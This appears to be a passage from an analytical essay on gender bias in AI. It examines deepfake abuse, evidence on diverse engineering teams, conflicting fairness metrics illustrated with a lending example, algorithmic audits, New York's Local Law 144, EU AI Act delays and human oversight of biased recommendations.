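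If 10,000 comparable systems had been in use, the 59 would be 0.6% of them. The true share could easily be higher, since most systems never face a public test, but the collection gives no way to estimate it. The collection also ends in 2021, before general-purpose chatbots came into wide use.

Smith and Rustagi also write that 61.5% of the 59 systems with gender bias allocated resources, information or opportunities unfairly, and that 28.2% reinforced stereotypes, but neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of systems. All their percentages for types of harm would fit a total of 117, so they may have counted something other than systems. The article's examples are still useful, but the percentages need an explanation before anyone relies on them.

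### Sexual deepfakes

Danesi also teaches a course on digital violence, which covers a harm that involves no decision by an AI system. UPSA's course guide, *Violencia digital e IA generativa* (2026), includes "deep porn", its term for sexual images or videos faked with AI. The guide states that these generally affect women's rights. The course deals with real cases, the duties of platforms and international conventions on women's rights.

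UN Women's figures, as Radiocable reports them, show that such abuse is a real problem. In a survey of women who work as human rights defenders, activists and journalists, 6% had been the target of deepfakes of any kind, sexual or not. Another 12% reported that someone had shared personal images of them without consent, which doesn't require AI. The survey covered only women, all in exposed occupations, so it can't show whether women are targeted more than men. The security company Deeptrace provides better support for Danesi's view. In 2019 it counted almost 15,000 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornographic. The videos on the main deepfake pornography sites showed only women. Image generators have become far easier to use since then, so the number of videos is badly out of date.

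A hiring program can disadvantage women without anyone at the company intending it, and the evidence is a difference in outcomes between men and women across many decisions. A deepfake is deliberate: a person chooses a victim and uses a generator to make a false image of her. The generator may be working exactly as its user wants, and a single image is enough to do the harm. A generator that made equally convincing fakes of men and women would still hurt mainly women if most users targeted women. Researchers found the faults in facial recognition by comparing error rates by sex, but that comparison would show no fault in such a generator.

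Responsibility also differs, because the person who makes or spreads the image has deliberately wronged someone, while a biased ranking may involve no deliberate wrong. That person's guilt doesn't absolve the companies involved. Balmaceda and colleagues reject a sharp line between the design of a technology and its use. They were writing about facial recognition, but their argument applies well here too. A developer decides whether a generator will turn a photograph of a real person into a nude image, and a platform decides how quickly to remove the result.

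## The remedies: diverse teams, bias testing, audits and human control

Danesi wants binding law rather than voluntary codes of ethics. In *Auditing Algorithms As Way To Prevent Algorithmic Bias*, a 2024 policy brief for the G20 governments, she and Torres Jarrín argue that ethical principles without legal force end up having no effect. They cite Amazon's recruiting tool as one example of bias. They call for compulsory supervision of high-risk systems, those that could do people serious harm, for example by discriminating. The full text, T20 Brasil's *Auditing algorithms*, also calls for an expert committee to advise the public sector, an international treaty on disruptive technologies, and teaching about these technologies at every level of education.

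In her 2025 article, Danesi proposed four commitments. High-risk systems should undergo compulsory audits, and the public should know where institutions and essential services use AI. No important decision should rest on an algorithm alone. The people who design and supervise systems should represent different genders, cultures and social backgrounds.

Her book also calls for explainable systems and specific laws, and argues that some decisions should not be automated at all. Sáenz Leandro, who reviewed the book, devised a formula to summarize its approach: human control plus a right to information equals a right to informed decisions.

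### Do diverse teams build fairer systems?

The case for more women in AI combines two claims. The first is that women should, as a matter of justice, share in well-paid, influential work. This would hold even if mixed teams built systems just as biased as those of other teams. The second is that women's presence makes the systems less biased. Unlike the first, this is a causal claim and needs experiments to support it.

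Pamela Scheurer, co-founder and technology chief of the data company Nubimetrics, told the Argentine business newspaper El Cronista that it doesn't matter whether programmers are men, women or transgender, because a society that discriminates will get the same result from its AI. She also said that women had contributed a great deal to her team. Two others in the article disagreed with her about programmers. The software architect María Paula Prado Ramírez said that women's participation in the preliminary studies makes models more inclusive, and Ezequiel Glinsky of Microsoft Argentina called diverse teams fundamental. None of the three gave measurements to support their view.

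Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) studied this question experimentally in *Biased Programmers?*. About 400 machine-learning engineers, 29% of them women, each wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of biographical details found in a job application. The researchers knew the true scores of the 20,000 people, so they could measure each program's errors. They also tested the programs on pairs of applicant profiles that were identical except for gender.

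Some engineers received sound training data, while the others received data that left out certain kinds of people, as real data often do. Biased predictions came mostly from the biased data. The researchers found no evidence that women's programs were less biased than men's. A simple reminder about bias improved accuracy, but mainly by making the errors less erratic. Technical advice reduced bias among engineers who understood it, but most didn't follow it.

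This evidence largely supports Scheurer, but mixed teams had one advantage. The errors in a man's and a woman's programs tended to be more independent than those in two men's programs, so averaging across genders gave better predictions. Suppose one program overestimates an applicant's score by 10 points and another by 6. Their average is 8 points too high. If the second program had underestimated the score by 6, the average would be only 2 points too high. This improves accuracy but doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between men and women.

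The experiment also left out the stage at which diversity might matter most, when a team decides what to predict and which data to use. The researchers made those choices themselves and formed "teams" by averaging finished programs, so nobody had a chance to ask a colleague whether the target was fair or who was missing from the data. Ferrante worries about teams without varied points of view making these choices.

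Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, came closer to that stage. They asked 27 pairs of software students to rate 24 proposed features for a bank's lending system. Eight features promoted fairness and eight threatened it, such as one that singled out applicants from poor neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. Pairs with at least one LGBTQ member made an average of 6.92 fair decisions out of a possible 16, against 6.50 for the other pairs. The pairs with an LGBTQ member rejected more of the harmful features (5.23 against 4.29) but gave top priority to fewer of the helpful ones (1.69 against 2.21).

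That is weak support for the word "promotes" in the title. The sample was too small for a test of statistical significance, and the researchers decided after the sessions to divide the groups by sexual orientation, because this gave them two groups of similar size. They didn't compare teams by gender.

People who work in the field mostly believe that diverse teams help reduce bias. In *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 professionals at a software company in Brazil and Portugal, who credited diverse teams with noticing biases and questioning assumptions. The practitioners in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) likewise treated a homogeneous team as a warning sign. Their experience deserves some weight, but interviews can't establish that the finished systems were less biased. For now, justice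 is the stronger reason to hire more women. A company with a mixed team still has to test its program for bias.

### Bias tests and why they conflict

The simplest test uses the selection-rate ratio, here the women's acceptance rate divided by the men's. Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) generally counts as evidence that a selection method has an adverse impact. A low ratio is a reason to investigate rather than proof of discrimination. The test is also unreliable for small numbers. If a company accepts four of five men and three of five women, the ratio is 0.75, and accepting one more woman would raise it to 1.

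Even with large numbers, a perfectly accurate model can fail the four-fifths test. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 80 of the men and 60 of the women would repay it. A perfect model approves exactly those 140 people, so it treats men and women who would repay alike. But the women's approval rate divided by the men's is 0.75 (60% divided by 80%), which is below the 0.8 the test requires.

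The lender could pass by approving four women who won't repay, or by refusing five men who would. It could also ignore the women's finances and choose 80 of them by lottery.

| Lending policy | Men approved | Women approved | Selection-rate ratio | Good payers refused | Bad loans made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Four more women | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 0 | 4 |
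| Five fewer men | 75 | 60 | 0.80 | 5 men | 0 |
| Lottery for women | 80 | 80 | 1.00 | about 12 women | about 32 |

The lottery has the best ratio but is the worst policy for women who would repay, because it turns away about one in five of them. It also lends to about 32 women who can't keep up the payments, which harms them.

Statistical parity requires equal approval rates for men and women, while equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among the men and women who would repay. De Souza Santos and colleagues note that meeting one definition of fairness can make a system less fair under another. If men and women repay at different rates, even a model that predicts repayment perfectly meets equal opportunity but not statistical parity, so a better program can't remove the conflict.

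Before running any test, an auditor therefore has to decide which kind of equality the system should provide. Much depends on how reliable the recorded outcome is. Repayment is a fairly objective measure, although women may repay less often because employers pay them less. A manager's rating is more subjective. If managers underrate women, equal treatment of employees rated "good" is weak evidence of fairness, and the selection-rate ratio is a better indicator of bias.

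The ratio is also easier to calculate, because an auditor needs only each applicant's gender and the decision. Measuring equal opportunity also requires knowing which rejected applicants would have repaid, and a lender never finds that out. This probably helps explain why regulators like the ratio, but ease of calculation is a poor reason to treat 0.8 as the definition of fairness.

### What an audit involves

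Bloch-Wehba, Fernandez and Morar describe an algorithmic audit as a way to assess whether an automated process complies with the law or with a company's own rules. The company can do the audit itself or bring in an outsider. Danesi wants independent teams from several disciplines to do it, and compares their work to the external review of a company's accounts.

An auditor of a hiring program would first establish what the program decides, whom it affects and which laws apply, and then choose the fairness measure. The auditor would next examine what the program is trained to predict and the training data, including who is missing from it and who made the past decisions. The auditor would then compare acceptance and error rates for men and women, also breaking them down by race, and submit pairs of CVs that differ only in gender. It would be just as important to watch recruiters at work, since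 they may treat the program's suggestions as orders. The company would correct the faults the auditor reported, and the auditor would repeat the tests on the new version.

An impact assessment should begin before the system is in use, when an organisation can still decide not to use it. In its guide to Danesi's course, UPSA presents audits and impact assessments as new ways to protect human dignity.

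The comparison with accounting is imperfect because accountants work to detailed common standards. Two competent accountants should reach similar conclusions about the same books, but two algorithm auditors could disagree about whether the perfect lending model above passes.

### New York's compulsory audits

Danesi and Torres Jarrín cite New York City as an example of a place that already requires audits. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), enforced since July 2023, employers may use certain automated tools for hiring and promotion only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios by sex and race, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although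 ordinary discrimination law would still apply.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The title refers to a gap in the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and lets employers decide whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* adds that many employers didn't record applicants' race and gender, and that the city relied on complaints but had not received any.

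In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same companies. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city struggled to spot violations when employers hid their use of AI, which often left applicants unaware of it.

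The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better enforcement should lead to more published audits, but it is unknown whether it would also make hiring fairer, since both investigations covered compliance rather than how women fared.

Illinois has a more direct rule. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use in those decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Employers there can't comply merely by publishing a poor audit result.

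### Delays to the EU AI Act

Danesi and Torres Jarrín also praise the European Union's AI Act, which classes most hiring and credit-scoring programs as high-risk. They mention its requirements to examine data for possible bias and to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. As of December 2026, neither duty applies to these programs. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments that came into force on 27 July moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legislators wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

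The amendments do help auditors in one respect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This will probably matter more for race than for gender, because EU data protection law specially restricts data about ethnic origin but not data about sex.

Even after December 2027, the Act will require less than Danesi calls for. Developers of hiring and credit programs will generally assess their own compliance, without an independent auditor. Lenders will have to carry out the impact assessment, but most private employers won't.

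The computer scientist Natalia Bortagaray told La Voz in 2024 that people in Argentina were using AI without legislation. By 2025, Congress had debated several bills but passed no general AI law. A woman in Argentina who suspects that an algorithm has discriminated against her has to rely on older laws, mainly the 1988 anti-discrimination law and the 2000 data protection law.

### Can people correct a biased program?

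Danesi's demand for human responsibility will reduce bias only if the responsible person notices the program's mistakes. In a 2025 experiment, Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured particular racial groups. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations were strongly biased, participants followed them up to 90% of the time. The experiment tested race rather than gender, and real recruiters might take more care.

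Experienced staff can do better. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 on child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score when deciding which reports about children to investigate. If the county had followed the score alone, the disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been 20%. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9%. They could read each report, knew some of the score's weaknesses, and had the authority to overrule it.

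A recruiter often lacks these advantages. If a program ranks 500 CVs and the recruiter reads only the top 20, a woman in 300th place will be missed however carefully the recruiter reads. Useful human control would include checking a sample of the rejected CVs and recording how often recruiters overrule the program.

European courts have begun to examine whether human control is real or merely formal. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rules on automated decisions just by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests.

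Danesi's limits on automation go further, but keeping a program out of a decision doesn't make it fair. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020), managers decided whether to adopt AI for hiring and lending. Those who read that algorithmic bias was inescapable tended to fall back on human review, even when the AI would have reduced gender and racial disparities. Information about existing human decisions had the opposite effect. A ban on automation is easier to defend where a person is owed a hearing, as in a criminal trial, than where the only aim is to reduce bias.

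### Explanations and evidence

The explainable systems and right to information that Danesi calls for would help people challenge decisions, but an explanation of one decision rarely exposes discrimination. A rejected applicant might learn that a program deducted points for a career break, but not whether the deduction had excluded far more women than men, which she would need to show in a claim of indirect discrimination.

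Bartoletti and Xenidis (2023) make a proposal that is more useful to Danesi in *Study on the impact of artificial intelligence systems*, written for the Council of Europe. They suggest that governments consider requiring organisations that use AI to publish statistics that outsiders can use to assess discriminatory effects. They also recommend a fairer burden of proof and collective legal action. Muñoz Gutiérrez similarly argues for a collective understanding of equality in Latin American law in *La discriminación en una sociedad automatizada*.

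### Resistance and the power of the state

Danesi's book leaves open the question of how people resist algorithms. Sáenz Leandro points to research on "algorithmic resistance" and on how platform users and algorithms adapt to each other. An applicant who rewrites her CV to get past a screening program is doing something similar, without having to wait for a law or an audit.

Danesi's 2025 article partly answers this. She writes that citizens can't remain passive users, and wants them to learn about the technology, demand transparency and join public debates. She also points out that people train systems every time they use them, and pass on their own stereotypes. But she describes good citizens who work through public institutions, while the research Sáenz Leandro mentions is largely about people who find their own ways around a system.

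Danesi's proposals better address Sáenz Leandro's other concern, that governments may extend the power of technology companies. She lists justice, security and public administration among the sectors where audits matter most, and she wants public institutions to disclose the AI they use. Under such rules, Buenos Aires would have had to allow independent examination of its system for recognizing fugitives.

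Yet the law in Buenos Aires already required controls, and the city switched the system on without them. New York had an audit law and an agency to enforce it, but the agency missed most of the likely violations. A government that buys or promotes AI has reasons not to examine it closely, and Danesi and Torres Jarrín want governments both to encourage investment in AI and to supervise it. Their proposed expert committee would only advise the public sector. To restrain a government that ignores its own rules, an auditor would need to be independent of that government and have the power to get its systems switched off.
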